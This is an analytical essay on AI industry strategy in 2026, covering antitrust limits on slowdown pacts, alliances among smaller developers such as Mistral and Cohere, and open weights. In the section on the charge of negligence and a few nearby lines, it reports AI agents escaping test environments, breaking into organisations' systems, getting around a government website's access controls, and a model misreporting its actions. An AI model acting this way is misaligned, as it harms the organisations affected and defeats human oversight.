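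Help with compliance may matter, judging by how well 16 companies kept an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, all scored at least 66%. The other ten, which included Apple, IBM and Nvidia, averaged 41%, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The Forum publishes technical guides on how to keep such promises, which probably helps its members, though companies that care about safety may also be more likely to join.

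### Why slowing down together may be illegal

American competition law treats promises to test models very differently from promises to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between rivals by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification.

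A pact to slow AI down can look like a limit on output. If Anthropic and OpenAI agree not to train or release a stronger model before a certain date, customers have fewer products to choose from, just as they would if two steelmakers agreed to close furnaces. The companies would reply that they were preventing a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be kinder to AI developers, because the possible harm is so large and would fall mostly on people outside the deal, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

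The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pact. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and tell the others, who would then stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions of this scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and decides when the companies must pause. A formal agreement between the companies is the most likely to work, because clear duties and penalties for cheating hold a pact together. It also carries the most legal risk, because those terms prove in court that the pact exists.

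The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to joint research, including experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, and a company that loses may have to pay only actual damages instead of triple. Shared safety tests could well qualify, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). However, the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause.

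Amodei recognised the problem and suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". How much a waiver would help depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say that it doesn't intend to sue, but state attorneys general and private customers could still sue. Congress could go further by amending the research act to allow limits on output that are temporary, open to review and tied to a proven danger. Courts would then judge those limits under the rule of reason, and the companies would face lower damages, though they would not be completely immune. A law that required the companies to stop at a certain threshold would be safest for them, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

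The four consumers who have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google over an alleged slowdown pact will first have to show that the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must show more than rivals acting alike. Altman and Musk publicly endorsed Amodei's idea within hours, which looks more suspicious than mere imitation, but praising a proposal is different from agreeing to carry it out. The case looks weak on the public evidence. It can still make developers more cautious about what they sign, and defending even a weak case costs money.

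A follower has a particular reason to worry about that, because each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for all the damage the agreement caused. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a member who pays cannot make the others contribute. In theory, Cohere could owe triple damages for a slowdown in sales of Claude and ChatGPT. Plaintiffs would normally pursue the richest defendants first, but a small company could still struggle to survive the threat.

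Mistral would also have to satisfy European law, which forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made cars dirtier, a pause is meant to make AI safer, and European law allows some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm. But the case shows that companies can break the law by agreeing to hold back a technology, even if they never discuss prices.

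### Signing without enforcement

The pacts that avoid these legal problems do so largely by requiring less of their members. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks effective means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Mistral paid no fine for missing the Seoul deadline. Leading developers have broken promises too. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By the following April, three of them had not given Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, citing Politico. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have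 to accompany them.

This objection is close to decisive against a promise to slow down. A company that keeps such a promise while its rivals cheat falls behind them, so it needs some assurance that cheating will be penalized.

Sharing information about accidents, by contrast, is useful even if nobody can punish a company for staying silent. If OpenAI explains how its agents got out in July, Mistral can check its own test environment the next day. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who report. The law is also more favorable to this kind of cooperation. A 2015 act gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, and Felstead suggests a similar one for dangers from AI.

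Smaller developers have the most to gain, since they are largely outside the existing channels for sharing safety information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share such information with each other. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, none of which is a smaller developer. The Paris Call could give Mistral and Cohere a way to take part in this kind of sharing.

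So far it has given them little. The signatories made a general commitment to share information, but on serious incidents they only recognised the value of better reporting and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet that pilots don't, because a frank report could help a competitor or be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A follower that signs would do well to press for a confidential body to receive the reports, and for Google to join, since a warning system without one of the three leaders will miss some of the most important accidents.

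## The case for an alliance among smaller developers

Smaller developers can also form an alliance that excludes the leaders. Mistral and Cohere, for example, could train one large model together instead of each training a smaller one.

An alliance among smaller developers would resemble what states do when they balance against a stronger power. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states with a free choice tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them. The weaker side also needs its members more, so it has to listen to them. Mistral, for example, would probably have more say in a partnership with Cohere than in one with OpenAI.

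Balancing works best before anyone has become dominant. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) describes a model by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook in which any group of countries with more than half of all resources can take what the others have. A country survives only if some winning group would lose without it. With resources of 40, 35 and 25, any two countries can beat the third, so all three are safe. With 60, 25 and 15, the largest country can win alone, so the other two do not survive.

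### A three-way contest

A race between AI developers is less predictable than that, since a weaker developer may make a lucky breakthrough. Suppose three developers have strengths of 50, 30 and 20, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to the power *m*.

If *m* is 1, their chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. The two weaker developers can pool their strengths and match the leader, which gives them a combined chance of 50%. But if they win, they must then compete with each other for the prize. By the same rule, the stronger ally wins that contest three fifths of the time, so its overall chance is still 30% and its partner's is still 20%. The economist Kai Konrad calls this the "paradox of alliance formation".

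If *m* is 2, strength counts for more than its share, and alliances change the odds:

| Alliance | Strength 50 | Strength 30 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 30 and 20 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 50 and 30 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 50 and 20 | 73% | 16% | 12% |

The two followers do best by allying with each other. A follower that sides with the leader almost certainly shares in a victory, but then has to face the leader alone and usually loses. These figures are only an illustration. They are based on a fixed strength for each developer and don't include the losses from competing.

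The result holds more generally. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, showed that two of three parties will ally only if combining their strength brings increasing returns, meaning that it counts for more together than separately. When an alliance forms, it tends to unite the weaker parties against the strongest.

AI development probably has increasing returns, because a developer pays for a training run once, however many customers use the model. Two followers that each pay for a mediocre model could instead share the cost of a better one, and customers have little use for a second mediocre model. But each further improvement tends to take a much larger increase in computing power, so doubling the budget may not improve the model much.

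In the 1950s, the sociologist Theodore Caplow had reached a different answer about groups of three. His theory assumes that allies combine their strengths, that the stronger party controls the weaker, and that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) put the theory into mathematical form. If the parties' strengths are 40, 35 and 25, Caplow would expect the weakest to ally with either of the others, while the middle party would want only the weakest. If one party is stronger than the other two combined, he expects no alliance at all. If the strengths are 50, 30 and 20, the two weaker parties together exactly match the strongest. They can block it but can't control it, so Caplow expects one of them to join it.

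The two theories disagree because allied followers who only match the leader's strength gain nothing in Caplow's theory, but have an even chance of winning in the contest. The contest seems closer to how companies compete, but the example favors the followers by making them together as strong as the leader. Before its listing, Anthropic hoped for a valuation about sixty times Mistral's. If a leader is sixty times as strong as each of two equal followers, and *m* is 2, an alliance still doubles each follower's chance of winning, from about 1 in 3,600 to about 1 in 1,800.

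A leader can also break up an alliance by offering one member a share of the prize. In the example with *m* at 2, it could promise the weakest developer 20%, more than the 15% that developer expects from the other follower. The leader would still keep about 64%, compared with 50% if it faced the two together. A developer that accepted would be doing what Schweller called bandwagoning for profit. Preston, who studied Caplow's theory, argued that when alliances are temporary, weak but competitive people may also join the strongest party by mistake, even though they would gain more by combining against it.

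If the alliance won, its members might turn on each other. Bloch describes a four-party version in which the three weaker parties unite against the strongest, provided the strongest is more powerful than the two weakest combined. If they win, the two weakest then unite against their former ally. Mistral, perhaps the strongest partner in an alliance of followers, would have reason to fear the same treatment.

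### Free-riding and the division of the prize

The developers in this example put all their strength into the alliance. Real allies decide how much to contribute, and each wants the other to contribute more. In *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, Boudreau and Sanders study contests in which this can ruin an alliance.

Suppose three equal companies compete for a prize worth $9 billion, with *m* at 1. Each does best by spending $2 billion, which gives it a one-in-three chance of winning and an average profit of $1 billion. If two of them ally and agree to split any winnings equally, each has less reason to spend, because half the benefit goes to its partner. Their combined spending falls from $4 billion to $1 billion, and their joint chance of winning falls from two thirds to one third. Each ally still makes $1 billion on average, because the lower spending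 offsets the lower chance of winning, but the outsider's average profit rises from $1 billion to $4 billion.

Some models are more encouraging. Garfinkel (2004) found that free-riding can make an alliance worthwhile, even without increasing returns, because members who hold back waste less on the contest. An alliance may also help followers held back by a lack of money. Bloch reports a model by Konrad and Dan Kovenock in which the highest spender always wins and each party has a fixed budget. Two followers that would make nothing alone can profit by pooling their money, provided each has more than half the leader's budget, and Mistral has far less than that.

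The value of an alliance also depends on who joins. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2015), a laboratory experiment with three players, weakly motivated players had an incentive to join alliances and rely on strongly motivated players, who therefore preferred to stand alone. Konrad and Morath (2018) add that a strong player may pretend to be weak so that its ally does more of the work. A developer could do this fairly easily by keeping its best unpublished research to itself.

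Boudreau and Sanders' remedy is to divide the winnings in proportion to what each ally contributed. In their model, this works fully when the allies also lower each other's costs. Their evidence comes from NATO. In the early 1960s, NATO relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member whatever it paid, and the larger economies spent a bigger share of their income on defence. From 1967 NATO put more weight on conventional forces, which mostly benefited the countries that paid for them, and the larger economies no longer spent a bigger share. The pattern returned in the 2000s, after members' shares of the costs had stopped matching their shares of the benefits. Much else happened over those decades, including the end of the Cold War, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

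Once a jointly trained AI model exists, every partner can use it equally well, however little that partner contributed. Alliances that rely on nuclear deterrence have the same problem. AI developers would have to tie licences or shares to contributions before they start, and agree on how to value researchers relative to chips.

Precise terms also make it easier to tell whether an ally has kept its word. Bloch cites an early study which found that only 27% of allied states honoured their commitments. Later researchers checked what each treaty required and under what conditions, and put the figure at about 75%.

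### One shared laboratory

Followers need an ally with much more money than they have, and the most likely candidate is a government. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues call on governments to build advanced AI together. The group formed largely around Oxford's AI governance researchers and includes Yoshua Bengio. The paper uses the term "bridge powers" for countries that have talent, data and some computing power but can't stay at the frontier alone. By the group's figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

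Governments in the partnership would pool their chips to train general models and share the cost of cleaning and labelling data. They would also try to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already left for American companies and may not want to return, so it makes the plan look more promising than it is.

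The group projects these costs for a single leading training run and a single leading computing cluster, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Training run | Computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

Mistral's €3 billion round would pay for about half of the 2028 run. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing would buy nearly four of the 2028 clusters. Governments could also provide such sums. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including money for five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each.

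These projections could easily be too low. Abecassis and colleagues extrapolated from past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and they warn that this method is unreliable. The training figures leave out salaries and cover only one run each, while a leading developer may do several runs a year and also needs many smaller experiments. Amodei had predicted runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times the group's figure for that year.

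The group also compares the partnership with three alternatives. Countries can buy access to closed models, but the supplier may cut them off. They can use open models, which were more than six months behind the best closed ones by one of the group's estimates, or they can back national champions, which would each pay for much the same infrastructure and probably still trail. The partnership ranks best on every criterion, partly because the comparison leaves out the difficulty of getting a dozen governments to agree.

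The plan could be awkward for the companies it is meant to help. If a public partnership trains the general models, firms such as Mistral could concentrate on adapting them to particular uses. They would save a great deal of money but give up the work that makes them independent developers.

### Germany and Canada

Germany's government plans to help found at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030, under a strategy it presented in November 2026, according to the Romanian news site DCNews. It also wants to work closely with France and Canada and to act as an anchor customer by giving European suppliers large, dependable contracts. Notizie.it's *Germania vuole una nazione sovrana dell’IA entro il 2030* (2026) reports that the draft also calls for a 300% increase in data-centre capacity over 2025 levels. In line with this target, Chancellor Friedrich Merz later promised to at least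 quadruple the country's AI computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Germany plans to quadruple AI capacity by 2030*.

The money for new laboratories is still small. SPRIND, Germany's federal innovation agency, is running a €125 million contest called Next Frontier AI for teams across Europe. According to Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi*, up to ten teams can receive €3 million each in the first stage. The best teams advance to a second stage worth up to €8 million each, and at most three reach the final stage, worth up to €15.5 million each. A team that won the maximum at every stage would receive €26.5 million, about 6% of the cost of a leading training run in 2025.

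Jano Costard, who runs the agency's contests, calls the money only a first step towards billions in further investment. He also says Europe can't compete with Anthropic's existing products and has to find new kinds of AI. If he is right, a small budget is less of a handicap at first, because the teams are testing ideas that the leaders may have neglected. But a team that finds a good idea will need a lot of computing power to exploit it, and the leaders could copy it as soon as they learn of it.

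Canada has put more money into an existing company. Before the federal budget in autumn 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would invest $1.6 billion (presumably Canadian) in Cohere. "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else," he told reporters, according to Global News. The investment strengthens one follower without uniting it with others, so by itself it is closer to internal balancing than to an alliance. Cohere has also found a partner abroad.

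### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company founded in Heidelberg in 2019, announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, presents the deal as an attempt to compete with the industry's largest companies. The combined company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose* puts the combined company at more than 1,000 staff and a value of around $20 billion, and reports that the two companies expected to complete the merger by the end of the year if regulators approved.

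Cohere is in effect buying Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha's shareholders are to receive one Cohere share for every nine they hold, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. In September 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever larger models, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. The company turned to software that lets organisations use other companies' models, though it still develops some specialised models.

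The merger therefore brings Cohere mainly customers and political support, and less technical strength than one might expect from two AI developers joining forces. Aleph Alpha has contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, and the German government plans to be an anchor customer of the new company. Aleph Alpha's revenue was probably not the attraction. Marchandon, in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million in 2025, while Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts showed less than €1 million for 2023.

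The most valuable partner may be Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and more than a fifth of Aleph Alpha. It is investing about €500 million in the combined company and will provide computing capacity through its cloud business, Stackit. It is also spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a German data-centre campus that could hold up to 100,000 AI chips. Schwarz doesn't compete with Cohere to build leading models, so it has little reason to withhold capacity. But €500 million is about half the projected cost of one leading training run in 2026.

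Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, calls its merger with Cohere "a real counterweight" for organisations that don't want to depend on a single supplier or country, according to ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*. That is plausible for governments and banks that want to run AI on their own computers, but nothing in the terms suggests that Cohere will soon match the leaders' best models.

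However, the merger is quite a sound way to organise an alliance. Its share exchange settles in advance how the partners will divide any profits, so neither can gain at the other's expense by holding back work. But Aleph Alpha stops being a separate company. An analyst at the research firm Forrester still expects the German side to keep real power, because Schwarz and Berlin supply much of the money and political backing.

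### Duplication and national rivalry

Germany's three laboratories could duplicate one another's work. If each did one leading training run in 2028, the runs would cost about $20 billion at the blueprint's prices, and Europe might end up with three similar models. A single laboratory would be cheaper, but it could spend everything on the wrong approach. Abecassis and colleagues suggest many small research projects and only a few large training runs, which seems the best way to limit both risks. Costard's contest could fit that pattern if the finalists later shared their computing power.

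Governments might still want three laboratories because each could be in a different country. Under the blueprint, there would be fewer main facilities than member countries, so some governments would have to pay for jobs and data centres abroad. Cohere has avoided choosing between Canada and Germany by having headquarters in both. In the summary of its announcement, it also promises to invest in both (Cohere, 2026). Splitting headquarters and investment this way is manageable with two countries but harder with ten. Mensch welcomed Germany's ambition but told reporters that there was no such thing as a national AI strategy and that Europe needed a common one. He may well be right, though a European strategy would also suit Mistral, which already sells across the continent.

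The blueprint points to Airbus and CERN as evidence that countries can build advanced technology together. But Airbus, which began in 1970, did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. ITER, an international fusion project the blueprint also mentions, is many years behind schedule. AI developers measure leads in months, so a partnership would need to make decisions far faster than any of these projects did. Abecassis and colleagues recognise this and want appointed managers to run the project day to day, but the governments paying for it would still have to avoid interfering.

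Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, thinks countries should stop trying to build every part of AI themselves. She proposes small coalitions whose members have different strengths. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, and German and South Korean firms purify much of the silicon that China uses. Such a coalition would avoid much of the duplication, which fits the finding that alliances work better when members lower each other's costs. It would also have a threat that leaders must take seriously.

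Mistral already works with ASML and Airbus, so it could become the AI developer in such a group. But it could use ASML's position in a dispute with OpenAI only if ASML and the Dutch government agreed, and ASML would risk its own sales by agreeing.

### A third racer

A successful alliance could make AI development more dangerous. Under the blueprint, the alliance would try to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it, which would add another competitor to the race between American and Chinese developers. Earlier work that Bloch surveys suggests that opponents spend most when they are evenly matched. If this holds for AI, an alliance that almost catches up would give the leaders more reason to hurry than one that stays far behind. Anthropic, for example, would find it harder to delay a training run for six weeks if a well-funded European rival were only a month behind.

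Abecassis and colleagues expect their partnership to be more careful because it wouldn't have to satisfy shareholders and could specialise in reliable systems. It might also attract researchers who dislike how the leading companies work, and so push those companies to improve. These are advantages, but governments can be impatient too. The blueprint lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members, and a government that has paid for them may not accept a long delay.

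The objection is much weaker against alliances that don't try to reach the frontier. The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha turns two companies into one, and Aleph Alpha had already dropped out of the race. Shared safety tests or joint lobbying add no competitors.

### Building on other people's models

An alliance may be unnecessary if Europe can gain from AI without training the best models, as von der Leyen holds. Leading EU politicians took the same position in September 2026, according to DCNews.

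The German search engine Ecosia stopped using Mistral's models because they did not meet its needs. Its chief executive said that switching to Chinese models had halved its costs and improved performance overall. An alliance that produced a slightly better European model would still have to compete with Chinese models on price. Public contracts would help, but a company like Ecosia has no obvious reason to pay more to address a government's security concerns.

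The case for building on foreign models is strongest while several suppliers compete and customers can switch between them. It is weaker if all the suppliers are subject to the same government's orders, as European users found in June when they lost access to Anthropic's best models. Mensch's worry about losing access to new Chinese open models applies to American ones too, since the blueprint predicts that security agencies in both countries will press for limits once such models become dangerous enough.

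This risk justifies having a European alternative, though it may not need to be the best model. A hospital that loses access to Claude needs a model good enough to let it keep working. Mistral Large 4 already scores about as well as OpenAI's cheapest current model, so Europe may be close to having an adequate backup for many ordinary tasks. Keeping that backup up to date would cost far less than trying to overtake Anthropic, and it would give smaller developers a more realistic reason to pool their money and chips.

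## The case for staying independent

Mistral wants to build Europe's alternative itself, without a patron or slowing down. When Amodei urged the industry to pace itself, Mensch answered "Don't pace", according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. In September 2026 Mistral also said incumbents were using the moment to consolidate.

Other followers were less blunt. Black Forest Labs objected to arbitrary thresholds in rules. Hugging Face's chief executive rejected a slowdown but backed Amodei's plan to put independent evaluators inside the leading companies. That position makes sense for a company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Slower training would not have fixed the badly sealed test environment, but an evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the problem.

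### The charge of negligence

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet the company's safety standards. The next day Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch wanted companies to build systems that can contain AI agents, and that Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mistral already supplies its business customers with tools for monitoring agents, so Mensch was recommending a kind of product his company sells.

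He had been more dismissive in February. Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026) reports that he called warnings of catastrophe mostly a distraction and the extreme risks science fiction. He thought the real danger was that a few American companies could influence how people think and vote. In an October radio interview, covered in ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), his main concern was again concentration, and he warned that two or three companies might control the technology. He blamed the recent escapes on poor design and supervision, and pointed out that AI is still software, which its operators can switch off.

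Some of the incidents fit his account. According to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic*, Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations' systems during tests that an outside company had set up wrongly. A properly closed test environment would probably have prevented the break-ins, however fast AI development was moving.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain that way. In OpenAI's internal tests, it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and sometimes carried on without the user's consent. Better containment would limit the damage from such a model, but its users would still have to deal with its dishonesty. An off switch helps only once somebody notices a problem. In June, an OpenAI agent doing the ordinary task of gathering health statistics got around the access controls of an Australian government website.

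*Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* reports that OpenAI doubts the industry understands alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. Mensch could fairly reply that a company that can't control its models should slow down by itself and leave everyone else alone. This argument holds while Mistral's models are weaker. If they catch up, Mistral will face the same problems, and it has not shown that it would handle them better.

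### Who pays for safety rules

Smaller developers complain that safety rules cost them proportionately more, that the leading companies write those rules, and that a slowdown would keep the leaders in front.

If all developers have the same duties, smaller ones must spend a larger share of their revenue on meeting them. A $10 million programme of tests and audits would have taken about 4% of Cohere's recurring revenue in 2025, but would take only 0.02% of the revenue of a $50 billion-a-year company. *Intelligence artificielle*, a column in the French magazine Contrepoints about Mensch's testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, similarly argues that American giants can absorb the costs of European regulation more easily. In a white paper, Mistral AI also complains of overlapping rules and of errands that require its chief executive to travel.

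But in March 2025 Mensch called Europe's fragmented market its biggest hurdle and played down worries about overregulation, according to Mobile World Live's *Mistral CEO stresses need for Europe to step up on AI* (2025). Many of the burdens in the white paper also have little to do with AI safety. Mistral would have to deal with 27 sets of national rules even if nobody regulated AI.

Some lawmakers have also exempted small companies. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois's SB 315 has the same revenue threshold. Cohere would have been exempt based on its 2025 figures. Mistral may already be above the revenue threshold or may cross it soon, since investors value the company at more than €21 billion.

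Black Forest Labs has a point about revenue thresholds, because a company with revenue of $490 million can build a model just as dangerous as one with $510 million. The amount of computing used in training is a better guide to danger, but governments disagree on where to set that threshold. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

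Mistral's training compute could easily fall between the European and Californian thresholds. Suppose each of the 3,800 processors that trained Mistral Large 4 performed a quadrillion useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent chips. They would pass the European threshold in about a month and the Californian one in about ten months. The same model could then face Europe's strictest duties but be exempt from California's.

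A threshold based on what a model can do would be less arbitrary, and some of the limits in Amodei's proposal work this way. But a small developer would have to pay for tests just to learn whether the rule applied to it. With crude thresholds, most small companies can at least learn cheaply that they are exempt, so small developers probably lose more than leading ones if lawmakers abandon crude thresholds.

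### Who writes the rules

The White House Accord is the best recent evidence that leading developers write the rules. AI Central, a blog hostile to the leaders' safety campaign, counts 308 words and no deadlines or penalties in the Accord. The blog argues that the signatories already had all the controls it describes. One line of the Accord adds that these measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" later. If Congress codified them without exempting smaller developers, those developers would have to hire auditors and set up new committees, while the signatories would already comply.

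Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the leaders' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors through compliance costs. His suspicion matters because his agency is investigating several of these companies, but it is not a finding.

So far this is mostly a warning about what could happen. The Accord is voluntary, and a company trying to burden small rivals would want the opposite of the revenue thresholds in California and Illinois. AI Central also notes that the Accord's terms are weaker than what any of the leaders had publicly demanded that month. They may have accepted a weak text because they could get nothing stronger, or because they never wanted much more. Either way, the Accord is one page long and nobody can enforce it, so it does little to restrict competition.

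David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". It probably isn't, but a rule can protect the public and also suit the company that proposes it. Anthropic also gave something up by its delay, as did OpenAI by cancelling a release. Mensch is hardly neutral either. El Español's *Europa y la IA* (2026) observes that his company's future depends on building the models he defends. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

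### Whether a slowdown protects the lead

Suppose Mistral is a year behind the leaders and everyone improves at the same speed. The effect of a slowdown depends on who takes part:

- If the leaders stop for six months and Mistral continues, the gap shrinks to six months.
- If everyone stops for six months, the gap is still a year.
- If everyone works at half speed, Mistral needs two years to reach the point where the leaders are today. The gap in ability stays the same, but it takes twice as long to cross.

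A slowdown protects the leaders only if followers have to slow down too. In its offer to slow down, Anthropic asks only developers near the frontier to do the same, so the offer would not affect Mistral yet.

A follower still has two decent reasons to object to a temporary limit that pauses the leaders. Followers learn from the leaders' products and published research, so the pause may slow them too, in which case the gap would shrink by less than six months. The limit could also become permanent, which would bind Mistral just as it caught up.

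Mensch weakens his position by playing down the American lead. He told CNBC that it was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close it "very significantly". Mistral Large 4 came out a week later and was still well behind GPT-6 Astra, though he may have meant a later model. If he is right, Mistral is close enough to the frontier for its refusal to matter to a pact, but if he is wrong, a slowdown by the leaders would help Mistral and he has less reason to oppose it.

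### Against patrons

Mensch set out his case against depending on foreign companies in an essay of 15 October, *Build or surrender*. He argued that Europe left internet platforms to the Americans and now pays more than €260 billion a year to American cloud and software companies, as Constantin reports. He expects AI to be worse because closed models have owners, unlike the open protocols the internet ran on. He wrote that Europe will get only "second tier export versions" if it gives up, according to ITPro.

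Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, offers some support for staying independent. He says software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. Without European models, that money goes to the United States.

In May, Mensch gave the French inquiry a more specific example. He advised against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan the French army's code, because the army would come to depend on it and would find that hard to reverse. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* adds his claim that Mistral's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same weaknesses. If that is true, the army doesn't need Mythos, but Mistral's models could also help an attacker about as much as Mythos could. That is awkward for Mistral because it sees no reason to slow down.

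El Español disputes most of the October essay. If models become cheap and interchangeable, most of the profit may go to the applications built on them. Smaller specialised models could also handle many critical uses. El Español accepts that downloading foreign models gives Europe no control over the next generation, but argues that Europe can be independent enough without that control.

El Español has the better argument about Europe as a whole, at least while good open models keep appearing. But it offers little to Mistral, which needs customers who will pay for its own models even if Europe can do well by using other people's. When a reporter asked Mensch whether firms should accept a worse price or weaker performance for the sake of sovereignty, he answered that there was no trade-off between competitiveness, quality and sovereignty, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*.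 Ecosia evidently did find a trade-off, because it left Mistral for cheaper Chinese models.

### Giving the weights away

Publishing a model's weights is the most distinctive way for a smaller developer to stay independent. Customers who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer, its investors or a foreign government decides, so choosing a small supplier is less risky. Unpaid outsiders also fix bugs and build tools for the model.

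Openness can also attract staff. Mensch told TIME in 2024 (*Mistral AI's CEO on Microsoft and Europe’s AI Ecosystem*) that many scientists joined Mistral because they liked working in the open. He guessed that the company had hired about 15 people who knew how to train models like its own, perhaps a tenth of the world's total at the time.

But giving models away doesn't pay for chips. In 2024 Mistral made its models available to Microsoft's customers in exchange for computing power, and it also released several closed models. Critics said it had abandoned its principles, according to Fortune (2025), though Mensch insisted Mistral was still committed to open source.

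*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when a developer benefits from opening its model. Each developer's position in the race is measured by its scientific progress. A developer that opens its model gains some progress from outside help, and each rival gains some by studying the model. A developer's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival. If everyone else is closed, opening raises the developer's payoff when its own gain is larger than the rise in the best rival's position.

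Suppose three developers score 60, 40 and 35. If the one at 40 opens its model, it might gain 3 points from outside help, while the leader learns little and gains 1. The gap between them falls from 20 to 18, so opening its model helps the smaller developer catch up. Now suppose the leader's closest rival is at 57. If the leader opened its model, it might also gain 3 points, but the rival could gain 5 because it would learn much more. The leader's advantage would fall from 3 points to 1, so it keeps its model closed.

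Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers far enough behind have an incentive to open their models. This fits the market fairly well. Mistral and several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed. But the result is purely theoretical, with no data on how much developers gain from opening their models.

The payoff also leaves out every rival except the best one. In the example, the developer at 35 might gain 10 points from the open model and reach 45, overtaking the company that released it, which is now at 43. Under the formula, the release is still a success because the company is closer to the leader. Mistral would not consider that a success, since it competes with other followers for many of the same customers.

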